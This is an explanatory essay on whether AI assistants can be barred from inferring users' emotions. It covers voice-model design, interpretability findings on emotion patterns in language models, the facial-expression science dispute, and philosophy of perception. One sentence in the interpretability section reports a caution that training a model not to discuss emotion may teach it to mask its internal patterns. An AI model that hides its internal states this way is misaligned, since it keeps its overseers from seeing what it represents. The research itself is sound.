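# Can conversational AI be barred from inferring users' mental states without banning ordinary perception?

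## What would it mean to bar an assistant from inferring mental states?

Conversational assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that answer people in written or spoken language. Emotion recognition is the older practice of using a computer to estimate what someone feels from their face, voice or writing. Some laws now restrict that practice while trying to leave room for plain observation. The EU AI Act forbids, with narrow exceptions, using AI to infer emotions such as happiness or anger in workplaces and schools, but its *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* exempts the mere detection of a smile or a raised voice. This distinction is awkward to apply to an assistant, which has to interpret people to answer them. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

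Suppose a customer rings a company's voice assistant about a subscription and, after some back and forth, says "Fine. Just cancel it." An observer could describe that moment in at least five ways:

1. The voice is 8 decibels louder than before.
2. The caller has raised their voice.
3. The caller sounds angry.
4. The caller is angry.
5. The caller will stay if offered a discount now.

The sections below refer back to these five descriptions because a ban has to draw the line between perception and inference somewhere among them.

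Every step down the list adds something, not just the step to "sounds angry", where an emotion word first appears and the line might seem to belong. Eight decibels is a meter reading, about a sixfold rise in sound power at the microphone. A caller who moves the phone from ten centimetres away to four produces roughly the same reading without speaking any louder. "Raised their voice" goes beyond the reading because it attributes the change to the speaker rather than the handset. "Sounds angry" describes the voice, or perhaps its effect on a listener, and can be true of an actor who feels no anger. "Is angry" describes the caller and can be false however the voice sounds.

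The prediction about the discount differs from the others because a company could make it without inferring anger. Given enough recordings of old calls, with a note of who accepted an offer, engineers could train a system to estimate the odds of acceptance directly from loudness and pacing. The system wouldn't need the label "angry", so a ban worded around emotions might not cover it.

### Signals, expressions, mental states and user models

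A *signal* is something measurable that a person gives off, such as loudness, typing speed, a facial movement or a choice of words. An *expression* is a signal described in everyday words that don't name a mental state, such as a smile or a raised voice. A *mental state* is what a person feels, wants, believes or intends, as distinct from what they visibly do. The decibel reading is a signal, the raised voice is an expression, and the caller's anger is a mental state. "Sounds angry" doesn't fit neatly into these categories because it uses the name of a mental state to describe a sound. The forecast about the discount is about behaviour, although most people who made it would be relying on a guess about what the caller wants.

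Wants are on that list of mental states, so a ban on inferring mental states, taken literally, would forbid the assistant to do what the caller asked. An assistant that cancels the caller's subscription has inferred that the caller wants this, and has also worked out what "it" refers to and that "fine" probably does not mean all is well. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), a product announcement for developers, says that a voice agent "needs to understand what someone means". Any ban worth discussing has to single out some mental states (presumably emotions) or some uses of them, and allow the rest.

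The fourth term, *user model*, means whatever an assistant holds about the person it is talking to, whether in its internal activity, its stored memory or its written output. Stored memory and written output are fairly easy to inspect, but internal activity is harder. Chen and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to recover a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from conversations with Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. The probes were right 94 to 98% of the time when the researchers first prompted the model about the user, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the model builds a picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier that saw only short runs of words and letters from the conversations, with no language model involved, did almost as well. The model may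 still have a picture of its user, but the probes' accuracy cannot establish this, because the information was already in the wording. This is a practical problem for a legal rule, since a test that finds "the user is upset" somewhere inside an assistant may have detected only the user's own message.

### How the call reaches the model

Software splits typed text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. A large language model takes in the whole sequence and produces a reply one token at a time. Voice, images and stored notes must also be put into a form the model can process, and the form used for voice has changed twice in a few years.

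The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models together. One transcribed the caller's speech, a language model wrote an answer to the transcript, and a third read the answer aloud. In such a chain, the language model received the words "Fine. Just cancel it," but not the 8 decibels. Justin Uberti and Zahan Malkani, two OpenAI engineers, write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026) that this sequencing "ignored cues such as tone and pacing." Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, fed the audio directly into a single model, which still waited for the speaker to stop before answering. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt.

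A product like this can now take the cancellation call. OpenAI offers GPT-Live-1 to other companies for phone lines, including customer support (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). GPT-Live-1 handles the talking and passes harder work to a second model, which may be a text model. This division matters for the five descriptions because the model on the line receives the loudness, while the model that looks up the account and decides about a discount may receive only the words, unless the first model also describes the tone ("customer seems annoyed").

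Images come in by a similar route. Google's current live models can watch a camera feed or a shared screen with the user's permission, according to Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue*. Memory usually comes in as text. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), a brief for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, describes assistants that store both facts users have told them and facts inferred from earlier conversations, and retrieve them when they seem relevant. In a harmless example from Meta, a user mentions being vegan, and later recipe suggestions leave out eggs. A note that a customer threatened to leave in March and stayed for 20% off would come in the same way, and would affect the discount before the caller had said anything.

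One general model handles all of this without a purpose-built emotion detector. Language models learn by predicting the next words in a huge body of human writing. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that keeping track of feelings helps with that task, because a frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one. The researchers, working at Anthropic, extracted patterns of internal activity for 171 emotion concepts from the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, they changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose towards dangerous levels, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker, though the message named no feeling.

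Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for patterns reserved for the user and did not find them. The model had one set for the current speaker and another for the other party, and it used the same two sets for the user, the assistant and invented characters. Removing the pattern for the user's anger would presumably also damage the model's understanding of an angry character in a story. Training a model not to talk about emotion does not help much either. Anthropic cautions in a plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), that such training may leave the patterns in place and teach the model to mask them.

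Silencing particular units in a model can weaken its recognition of an emotion without ending it, so "no detector to switch off" is slightly too strong. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, searched three open audio models for the units most selective for each emotion. When they silenced the top half a percent for one emotion, recognition of that emotion fell by roughly 11 to 15 percentage points, while recognition of the others barely changed. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, found that some units serve more than one sense, since silencing units identified from voices also impaired recognition of the matching emotion in faces. These units are spread through a model that does everything else too.

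Companies, meanwhile, advertise the ability. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists "Affective Dialog", which responds to users' emotional expressions, among the model's features. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Wu and Ding (2026) announce that Google's newer voice model is better at recognising pitch and pace, and in the next sentence that it is better at adjusting to "expressions of frustration or confusion". The post thus moves from measuring sound, as in a decibel reading, to hearing emotion in it, as in noticing that a caller sounds angry.

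### Why forbid it?

People who want a ban have two different complaints. One is that the inference may be wrong. In *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, then OpenAI's voice-capable model, 174 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences in a happy or an angry voice. Of the clips it agreed to label, it got 84.6% of the happy ones right but only 48.3% of the angry ones, about what guessing between two labels would give. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the small open models that Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested on both speech and faces were also unimpressive. When choosing among five labels for clips of podcast speech, they were right 27 to 37% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Larger commercial models may well do better.

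Barring an assistant from analyzing a user's voice does not prevent errors. *EmoRouter* (2026) describes a system that starts with the words alone and adds audio, then video, only when its confidence is low. From the wording of one utterance, the system chose "frustrated" by a narrow margin over "sad". Once it also had the slow, downcast delivery, it put "sad" at 97%. Under a rule that removed the audio, the system would still have inferred an emotion, but less accurately.

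The other complaint is that the inference may be accurate and give the company an advantage over the caller. A company that can tell which callers are about to leave, and which of them a discount would keep, can make its offer only to those few and give nothing to the patient customers who would have stayed anyway. Callers can't make similar inferences about the company. Berrick and Gray note that assistant providers know personalisation can lead to longer sessions and more sales, and they warn that people confide in these systems, which makes the resulting inferences more intimate. The company can gain the same advantage without hearing a voice, for example when a customer types "I'm furious, but I can't afford to switch."

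These complaints call for different rules. If the problem is error, a legislator can require testing, publish error rates, or keep emotion labels out of decisions where a mistake could do serious harm, and the case for an outright ban weakens as recognition improves. If the problem is power, better recognition makes it worse, so the rule has to limit what the company does with the knowledge. An accuracy standard alone would give the retention department better information to use on customers, and a limit on sales tactics alone would not help a caller whom an assistant mistakes for abusive and cuts off.

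The worry about both is that an assistant forbidden to notice distress or confusion would be useless, and sometimes dangerous. Dindar (2026), in *Sympatheia*, a design for an emotionally adaptive voice assistant, assumes that such a system must infer the user's emotional state to respond appropriately, but admits that everyday speech often carries weak or ambiguous cues. Berrick and Gray report a stronger claim about mental-health tools, which some researchers think cannot be effective without a deep understanding of the user, including their present emotional state.

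OpenAI already treats some inference about users' mental states as a safety requirement. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives results for conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the assistant. On deliberately hard self-harm cases drawn from real users' audio, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the model it replaced. The scores grade only the model's replies, and many users in danger say so outright, but a model probably could not do well on the less explicit cases if it ignored the speaker's state. OpenAI may also notify a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's when there are signs of suicidal intent, which is a mental state.

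The cancellation call raises a milder version of the same problem. The caller may be cancelling because the assistant has misunderstood them three times, or because they wrongly believe that cancelling will bring a refund. A decent human agent would notice the exasperation or confusion and address it before closing the account. To do so, the agent would infer much the same things about the caller as a colleague working out how small a discount to offer.

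## Do faces, voices and words show what a person feels?

An agent who hears exasperation in "Fine. Just cancel it" may be wrong about the caller. Psychologists have long disagreed about how well people can read each other's feelings, and Recital 44 of the EU AI Act gives doubts about the science as a reason for restricting emotion recognition. Most of the evidence concerns faces, which an agent on the phone can't see. But psychologists studying faces worked out how to test whether a signal reveals a feeling, and the same tests apply to a raised voice or a curt message.

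### Two theories of an angry face

Basic emotion theory, which the American psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, starts from six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. According to the theory, each has a typical facial expression, which evolved to signal it and which people everywhere make and recognise. In the typical expression of anger, the brows are furrowed, the eyes widened and the lips pressed together. Angry people often do only part of this, or smile instead, and the theory attributes these differences to manners, deliberate concealment or a local "dialect" of facial expression. It still assumes a core pattern from which an observer can diagnose the emotion.

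The psychologist Dacher Keltner and colleagues have since extended the list to about twenty states, including embarrassment, awe and sympathy. Their version ties expressions to emotions less strictly than critics sometimes suggest. Keltner and a co-author wrote in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between particular facial movements or vocal cues and every experience of an emotion. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues quote this passage in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the main critical review of the field.

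Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's first author, holds the rival constructionist view that "anger" names varied episodes with no common identifying pattern. On this view, an angry person may scowl in one quarrel and smile or stare blankly in another, depending on the situation and on what they are trying to achieve. In her Scientific American opinion article *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, Barrett compares an emotion to a species as Darwin came to see it, a population of differing individuals with no ideal specimen.

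Ekman's theory predicts that the typical expression of an emotion will appear in most episodes of that emotion, seldom at other times, and in every culture. Barrett's theory predicts that people will express the same emotion in many ways, that the same expression will accompany many different emotions, and that an observer will learn more from knowing the situation than from studying the face more closely. Both sides accept that expressions vary, but they disagree about whether enough regularity remains for someone to tell what a person feels. Companies selling emotion recognition need to know this too.

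### Reliability, specificity and generalisability

Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. The flawed studies they list include several of their own, which had presented posed scowls as "expressions of anger".

The review calls inferring anger from a scowl a reverse inference, because it goes from an effect back to its presumed cause. It sets four conditions for making such an inference. *Reliability* is how often people scowl when they are angry. *Specificity* is how rarely they scowl when they are not angry, for example when they are sad, puzzled or have indigestion. *Generalisability* is whether both results hold up across studies, outside the laboratory and in other cultures. *Validity* requires independent evidence that the person was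 angry, and the review found that researchers almost never test it.

The review counts reliability and specificity rates of 70 to 90% as strong support, 40 to 69% as moderate and 20 to 39% as weak. It took these thresholds largely from a 1999 paper that Keltner co-wrote, so Barrett's side did not invent them to suit its case.

Spontaneous facial expressions are unreliable signs of emotion because people usually don't make the predicted face when they feel one. The largest analysis available to the reviewers pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the predicted face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35% depending on the emotion. Field studies gave similar results. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and then 25 of 119 produced the cheek-raising smile that psychologists had taken as a mark of genuine happiness. All eight who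 did so in the first study were interacting with other people at the time, which suggests that the smile had at least as much to do with social interaction as with happiness.

Specificity is mostly unknown, because few studies report how often people make a face without feeling the emotion linked to it. Studies that have tested specificity in how people judge faces give little reason for confidence. The Hadza of Tanzania, who live largely by hunting and gathering, called a scowling face angry 65% of the time when they could use their own words. But they also often called frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces angry, so counting only the scowls would have made the result look like a success. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, which covers this work, reports little evidence of universal emotion perception.

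Much of the older evidence that facial expressions of emotion are universal depended on how researchers asked the question. Barrett reports that Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time when they match a posed face to a short list of emotion words, but that this agreement disappears after small changes to the task. People are more likely to choose "angry" when the list doesn't include "determined" or "puzzled".

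The famous New Guinea studies also look less decisive when examined in detail. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review from February 2026, reports that Americans recognised faces posed by members of a remote community "with high accuracy". Barrett and colleagues give mixed figures for one such experiment by Ekman. Thirty-four American students watched videotapes of nine people from the Fore community and chose among six words. They picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness and 51% for anger, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Guessing would give 17%. These faces were also posed, and in 2019 Barrett and colleagues could find no study that had measured spontaneous facial expressions during emotion in a small, remote society.

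Even professional actors vary in the facial expressions they use to portray the same emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers coded photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, including anger, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity.

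### One set of results, two readings

The most direct test of Ekman's prediction since then is *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), which pooled studies that recorded both emotion and facial expression. On a scale where 1 means the two always occur together, co-occurrence averaged 0.13 when only complete versions of the predicted expression counted, and 0.23 when partial versions counted too. The strength of the reported emotion correlated with the strength of the expression at 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

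Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) replied in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drawing the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They calculate that the link between feeling and face is as much as 50% stronger than a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than about three quarters of the effects that earlier meta-analyses found in social and personality psychology. They add that the link would have been stronger still if Durán and Fernández-Dols had included certain studies in their main analyses, such as those that compared a person's face at different moments or measured amusement.

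Both sides can be right, because "reliably" can mean two things. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable evidence that feelings and faces are connected, and it counts against the claim that faces carry no emotional information. But squaring the correlation gives 0.09, which means that differences in the strength of the emotion account for only about 9% of the differences in the face. That is enough to support a psychological theory, but it leaves about 91% unexplained for someone who wants to know whether a particular customer is angry. Durán and Fernández-Dols's reading is therefore more relevant to a ban, even if Witkower and colleagues have the better argument about how the effect compares with others in psychology.

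Defenders of universality have also changed the kind of evidence they collect. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used six million videos from 144 countries. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, English-speaking raters in India first labelled 186,744 clips, each one to three seconds long, with emotion-related words such as "awe" or "pain". The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce those labels for 16 kinds of facial expression. A second network sorted three million videos by what was happening in them, such as a wedding or weight lifting, and the researchers checked which expressions went with which events. Because the second network might have been using the faces as cues, they repeated the analysis on another three million videos, taking the context only from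 titles and descriptions. The pattern was similar but somewhat weaker.

Each kind of facial expression had its own set of typical contexts, and all 12 world regions shared 70% of that pattern. Keltner told Yasmin Anwar of UC Berkeley that the result supports Darwin's theory of universal emotional expression. Alan Cowen, the study's first author, was more careful and told Scientific American that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". Barrett objects that the raters could choose only emotion words, so the network learned to label as "anger" what a neutral observer might have called a "scowl", and that nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt.

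The 70% is still meaningful despite that objection. A network trained on raters in one country found the same facial expression at sporting events on every continent, which would not happen if faces were as free of pattern as a crude version of Barrett's view claims. But the finding links expressions to occasions. It does not show whether a man with the "triumph" expression at the stadium feels triumphant or is performing for the camera.

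Later work from the same tradition comes closer to measuring feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's facial reactions together with their own reports, and identified 12 dimensions of facial movement that distinguished one reported experience from another. Individuals differed greatly. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* instead studied what observers saw in faces. It found 28 dimensions of expression, 21 of them with largely the same meaning in six countries. However, another review from February 2026, *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, stresses that people in East Asian cultures are often markedly worse than Westerners at recognising the standard faces for fear, surprise, anger and disgust.

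The camps have probably moved closer than their public exchanges suggest. Faces carry some information about feeling, and more of it is shared across cultures than Barrett's popular writing implies. But a face alone is not enough to establish what a particular person feels.

### What a scowl is worth

The reliability figure measures how often angry people scowl, not how likely a stranger is to be angry when a system sees them scowl. Barrett has at different times put the figure at about 25% ([as the Association for Psychological Science quotes it]), 30% and 35%.

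 The middle figure appears in Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling*, and the highest, which counts partial scowls, in Barrett's own article for Scientific American. Take 30%. Since hardly anyone has measured how often people scowl when they are not angry, the illustration below simply assumes 5%. It also needs a base rate, the share of people who are angry in the first place. Suppose that is 5% too. Then

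P(angry | scowl) = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.015 / 0.0625 = 24%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 people. The second column shows the results for a laboratory test designed so that half the faces belong to angry people.

| Illustration with assumed rates, per 1,000 people | 5% are angry | 50% are angry |
|---|---|---|
| Angry and scowling | 15 | 150 |
| Not angry but scowling | 47.5 | 25 |
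| Chance that a person who scowls is angry | 24% | 86% |
| Chance that a person who does not scowl is angry | 3.7% | 42% |

The columns assume the same scowling rates and differ only in how many people are angry. A vendor could truthfully report that 86% of the people its system flagged in a balanced test were angry, then sell it to a shop where three in four flags would be false. If 25% or 35% of angry people scowl, rather than 30%, the share of scowling people in the shop who are angry changes only to 21% or 27%. The result depends far more on the assumed 5% of calm people who scowl, which is the number studies most often leave out. If 1% of calm people scowl, 61% of scowling people in the shop are angry, and if 10% do, only 14% are.

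People easily confuse how often angry people scowl with how often scowling people are angry. *What's Not Written on Your Face*, a summary for AI developers, concludes from the finding that a scowl indicates anger only 30% of the time, which does not follow. Even a diagram in the 2019 review confuses the two, defining positive predictive value (the 24% in the table) as the probability that an angry person is scowling.

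The same arithmetic can also favour machines, because an assistant on the cancellation call knows more about the caller than it would about a random stranger. If it has misunderstood the caller three times, the chance that the caller is angry may be near one half before the voice rises, and a cue as good as the imaginary scowl would then raise it to 86%. Most of that probability comes from the context, as one would expect from Barrett's theory. Barrett and colleagues suggest that many weak cues, measured together in one person over time, might identify emotions well. An assistant with a transcript, the caller's voice and a memory of earlier calls is closer to that proposal than to the face-reading software they criticise. Whether it succeeds has to be measured, and there are fewer measurements for voices and text than for faces.

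### Voices

Tests of emotion recognition from speech need labelled recordings, and the labels are the weak point. *EMONET-VOICE* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard collections, most of which consist of actors performing in studios. The "correct" answer for such a recording is often the emotion the actor was told to convey. He, Qi and colleagues tested GPT-4o on recordings labelled this way, so the score for angry clips measures how often the model recognised a performance of anger. Actors also exaggerate, which should make the task easier than it would be on a real call.

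Schuhmann and colleagues moved further from felt emotion by using synthetic speech. They prompted a speech model to perform like an actor at an audition, then asked six people with psychology degrees to judge 12,600 of the resulting clips. Two listeners rated one of 40 named emotions in each clip as absent, mild or intense. If both judged the emotion present, a third checked. Nobody in these recordings felt anything, so the ratings can only record how the voice sounds to trained listeners, not whether a speaker felt the emotion.

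The listeners often disagreed even about that. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that approaches 1 when raters' scores rise and fall together, was 0.14, and researchers commonly look for 0.7 or more. Schuhmann and colleagues attribute the low figure to the subtlety of the 40 categories rather than to careless rating. That is plausible, since listeners can't be expected to agree unanimously about "numbness" in a ten-second clip, and the models they tested did much better on anger than on quiet states such as concentration. But if the categories really are that subtle, there is no settled answer to whether a voice "sounds numb", so a machine can't find one.

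The researchers also trained their own recogniser, using emotion scores that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 had assigned to the audio. In the synthetic part of the training data, the recogniser was learning Gemini's ratings of emotions that another model had acted out. It matched the human experts' judgements more closely than the other systems in the comparison did. This is a real achievement in predicting how listeners will judge a voice, but it doesn't show whether the recogniser can tell what a caller feels.

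### Words

Researchers can test how well others read emotion in text by asking the writer. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers said they had expressed with the labels that other people and language models gave the same texts. Both the human and the model labels differed significantly from the writers' own. Human readers did better when they were demographically similar to the writer, but telling a model the writer's demographic traits helped only marginally.

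If knowing who wrote a message makes its mood easier to read, as in that second result, a company that wants its technology to make fewer mistakes has a reason to collect more personal information.

For *Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (2026), Tanaka, Uehara and colleagues recruited 199 Japanese crowdworkers, who produced 1,002 typed dialogues. In each dialogue, one partner told the other about a personal experience connected with an assigned emotion. After every message, both partners wrote down, in their own words, what they were feeling or intending at that moment. The researchers then had language models describe the same states from the dialogue.

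OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given no examples, covered 42% of what the writers reported, but only 15% of its statements had support in their reports. It made about 3.4 separate statements per message, compared with the writers' 1.35, so some of its coverage came from making more guesses. A smaller open model, which the researchers trained on the dialogues, covered 20% of the writers' reports, and 28.5% of its statements had support. The two models were nearly equal on the combined score, at about 14%.

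These figures somewhat understate the models' ability. Another language model scored the descriptions and gave no credit when one named the right emotion but added a reason that the writer had not mentioned. The task is also hard in a way that a customer call may not be, because someone recounting a past fright can enjoy telling the story. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and current models may well do better. But any reader can recover only so much from a message that leaves the feeling out, and this also limited the human readers in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*

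People can say how they feel in text, and a customer who types "I'm furious" gives much better evidence of anger than a furrowed brow does. Words can still mislead when people are being polite or sarcastic, or when a caller says "fine" without meaning it.

### Agreement with whom?

A system learns to reproduce its labels. The labels for Cowen and colleagues' network were the emotion words that Indian raters chose for short clips, and those for the EMONET-VOICE test were the emotions that psychology graduates heard. Neither set measures what the person recorded felt. A system that scores 95% against such labels can predict observers' judgments. Its score therefore supports the claim that a caller sounds angry (description 3), but does not directly support the claim that the caller is angry (description 4).

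Barrett and colleagues slightly understate what emotion-reading technology does when they write that it detects facial movements and not emotional expressions, which would place it at description 2, with the raised voice. A network trained on the word "anger" detects a lowered brow, but it also predicts how people of a certain background would interpret that brow, and it may reproduce their prejudices. Under a law that exempts the detection of a smile, a vendor could seek the same exemption for an anger classifier by describing it as a detector of facial movements and citing Barrett in support.

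Using self-reports instead of observers' labels helps, but people can misjudge their feelings, lack words for them or prefer not to say. Laboratory instruments can't settle the matter either. In anger, skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and brain patterns that separate emotions in one study have failed to do so in the next. A model's guess that a user is angry therefore can't be checked the way a guess about their age can be checked against a birth certificate. For this reason, the review recommends writing "agreement" where researchers usually write "accuracy".

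For some purposes, a company only needs its system to agree with human observers. If it wants an assistant to slow down and apologise when a voice would strike most people as irritated, listeners' impressions are the right thing to train on, and apologising to someone who was not irritated does little harm. The impression becomes a problem when it is recorded in a customer's file as "angry", because the next person or program to open the file can't tell that the entry began as a guess based on how the customer sounded.

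### What the science can settle

The dispute bears on the complaint that emotion inferences are wrong. It gives regulators good reason to distrust any system that claims to read feelings from a face or voice alone, to ask who labelled its training data, and to demand error rates measured on data where each emotion is as common as in real use. They have less reason to assume that an assistant following a whole conversation will fail in the same way.

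It does not address the complaint about power. Suppose 5% of callers were angry and a raised voice on the phone were exactly as informative as the scowl in the illustration. A company that offered a discount only to callers who raised their voices would make the offer to about 6% of callers and reach 30% of the angry ones, nearly five times as many as if it had picked the same number of callers at random. Three-quarters of the offers would go to people who were not angry, which the company could tolerate. If it used the same flag to cut off abusive callers, three-quarters of those it cut off would not have been angry, and they would be the ones harmed by the mistake.

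The prediction that the caller will stay for a discount (description 5) needs no emotion label. Unlike a label of anger, it can be checked against a real outcome, whether the caller stays. It would be just as useful to the retention department if Ekman and Barrett were both wrong about faces.

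## Is seeing that someone is upset already an inference?

The EU AI Act exempts detecting a smile, on the assumption that a system can detect something about a person without inferring what they feel. Whether this is possible depends partly on what "infer" means. Philosophers, perceptual psychologists and engineers each use the word differently, and a ban would cover much more under some of these meanings than others.

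### Three senses of "inference"

*Deliberate inference* is a person's reasoning from evidence to a conclusion. The philosopher Paul Boghossian gives the example of someone who recalls that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet. He reserves the word "inference" for reasoning that is conscious and voluntary, though it may be quick and take little effort. A reply to him, *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, relaxes this requirement to include people such as a tennis player who has no time to go through the premises but still acts for reasons. An agent on the phone who thinks "I've got this wrong three times and now they're being curt, so they're probably fed up" has made a deliberate inference by either standard.

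The term *unconscious inference* comes from the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology* explains that he thought perceiving itself involves inferences, some of which we are not aware of making. If someone closes an eye and presses gently on its outer corner, a patch of light appears on the side nearer the nose. Light that reaches the outer part of the retina normally comes from the nose side, so the visual system treats the pressure as light from there. The patch remains even though the person knows that a finger is causing it. Many perceptual scientists since Helmholtz have treated perception as an estimate of the most likely cause of ambiguous input. On that view, hearing that a caller has raised their voice, rather than moved the phone closer, already involves an inference.

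Engineers use *machine inference* to mean running a trained model on new input, as opposed to training it. In this sense, transcribing a voicemail, translating a menu and finding a smile in a photograph are all inference.

Suppose a statute forbids an assistant to infer what its users feel, want or mean. If "infer" includes unconscious or machine inference, the word covers everything an assistant can detect about anyone, because it has no other way to detect it. The assistant would break the law even by reading "I'm furious" as a statement of anger. The exemption for smiles would also make no sense, since a smile detector works entirely by machine inference.

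Limiting the ban to deliberate inference would make it too narrow. It would apply to assistants that write out their reasoning before they reply, because a line such as "the customer seems annoyed, so I should apologise" is fairly close to what the human agent does. A classifier that labels two seconds of audio "anger: 0.8" would be exempt because it doesn't deliberate.

### Inferring, simulating or seeing

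If people sometimes simply see that someone is upset and at other times work it out, a legislator might still hope to restrict a machine to the equivalent of seeing. Philosophers have long argued about whether people do simply see it.

The traditional view is that seeing that someone is upset is already an inference. John Stuart Mill held that we know other minds by analogy. We each know that, in our own case, feelings come between what happens to our body and what we do. We observe the same bodily events and behaviour in other people, and conclude that they have feelings in between too. Critics reply that this generalises from a single case, and that most people have little idea what their own face looks like when they are angry, so they could hardly begin by comparing it with someone else's.

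Theory-theory, a more recent account, also holds that we infer other people's mental states, but from something like a scientific theory of how beliefs, desires and feelings cause behaviour. People either build this theory up in childhood or get much of it from evolution. The account assumes that others' mental states are "completely hidden from the senses", as the psychologist Alan Leslie wrote in 1987 in a sentence quoted by Joel Krueger, who rejects the assumption. Simulation theory also treats mental states as hidden, but says we ascribe them by imagining ourselves in the other person's situation, without needing a theory. The agent on the phone imagines being misunderstood three times, finds the prospect irritating and ascribes irritation to the caller. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude reuses the same emotion patterns for the user, itself and invented characters, which looks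 a little like simulation, though it doesn't show that the model feels anything.

Defenders of direct perception deny that feelings are hidden. In *Zettel*, published after his death, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that we do not see a face contort and then infer joy or grief. We immediately describe the face as sad or bored, often when we cannot describe its features in any other way. Similarly, someone overhearing the cancellation call might notice the anger without being able to say whether the voice had become louder, faster or flatter. The five descriptions run from the weakest claim to the strongest, but a listener need not arrive at them in that order.

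Gallagher (2008), in *Direct perception in the intersubjective context*, argues that theory-theory and simulation theory both add a step that everyday understanding seldom needs. Seeing a coffee cup on a desk is direct in his sense because nobody has to conclude that the cup is there, even though seeing it takes a great deal of unconscious processing and background knowledge can influence it. Krueger and Overgaard, in *Seeing Subjectivity*, defend the same general view but think Gallagher overstates how often perception is enough. They think it falls short in situations such as dealing with strangers in unfamiliar settings and trying to discover hidden motives, and a retention call often involves both.

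Krueger and Overgaard's main argument for perception uses an optical illusion. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and one still looks longer even after the viewer has measured them. People normally abandon an inference when they have conclusive evidence against it. Similarly, a viewer who knows that an actress in a photograph was told to look angry won't believe that she is angry, but she still looks angry. Krueger and Overgaard conclude that the viewer detects the emotion by seeing it.

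But the actress isn't angry. A viewer who knows this still sees an angry look, which corresponds to "sounds angry" on the list and leaves "is angry" as uncertain as before. The argument separates perception only from deliberate inference, so it doesn't rule out Helmholtz's unconscious inference. His patch of light persists despite what the viewer knows, just as the Müller-Lyer illusion does.

Krueger and Overgaard set out and answer a dilemma from the philosopher Pierre Jacob about the gap between how people look and what they feel. If an angry expression is not the anger itself, we see only behaviour and have to infer the rest. If it is, anger is nothing more than behaviour, and the direct-perception view becomes behaviourism. They reply that an expression can be part of an emotion without being all of it. Seeing that part can then count as seeing the emotion, just as people who see the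 tip of an iceberg see an iceberg, although most of it is under water.

They support this with evidence that emotions weaken when people can't express them. Some people with Moebius syndrome, which paralyses the face from birth, describe their own feelings as reduced, and one study found that Botox injections also weakened people's emotional experience. This makes it plausible that expression contributes to feeling, but it is much weaker evidence that expression is part of the feeling, because a cause can strengthen its effect without being part of it.

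The iceberg comparison also fits awkwardly with how people behave. People usually don't make the predicted face when they feel an emotion, so most of these icebergs would have no visible tip or one of an unexpected shape. An actor can also make the face without feeling the emotion.

Roelofs (2017), in *Seeing the Invisible*, takes the middle position that we may experience another person as having a mind whose contents remain private, much as we experience a tomato as having a back we can't see. Krueger and Overgaard had already objected that we can walk round the tomato to see its back, but we can't bring another person's mind into view by moving.

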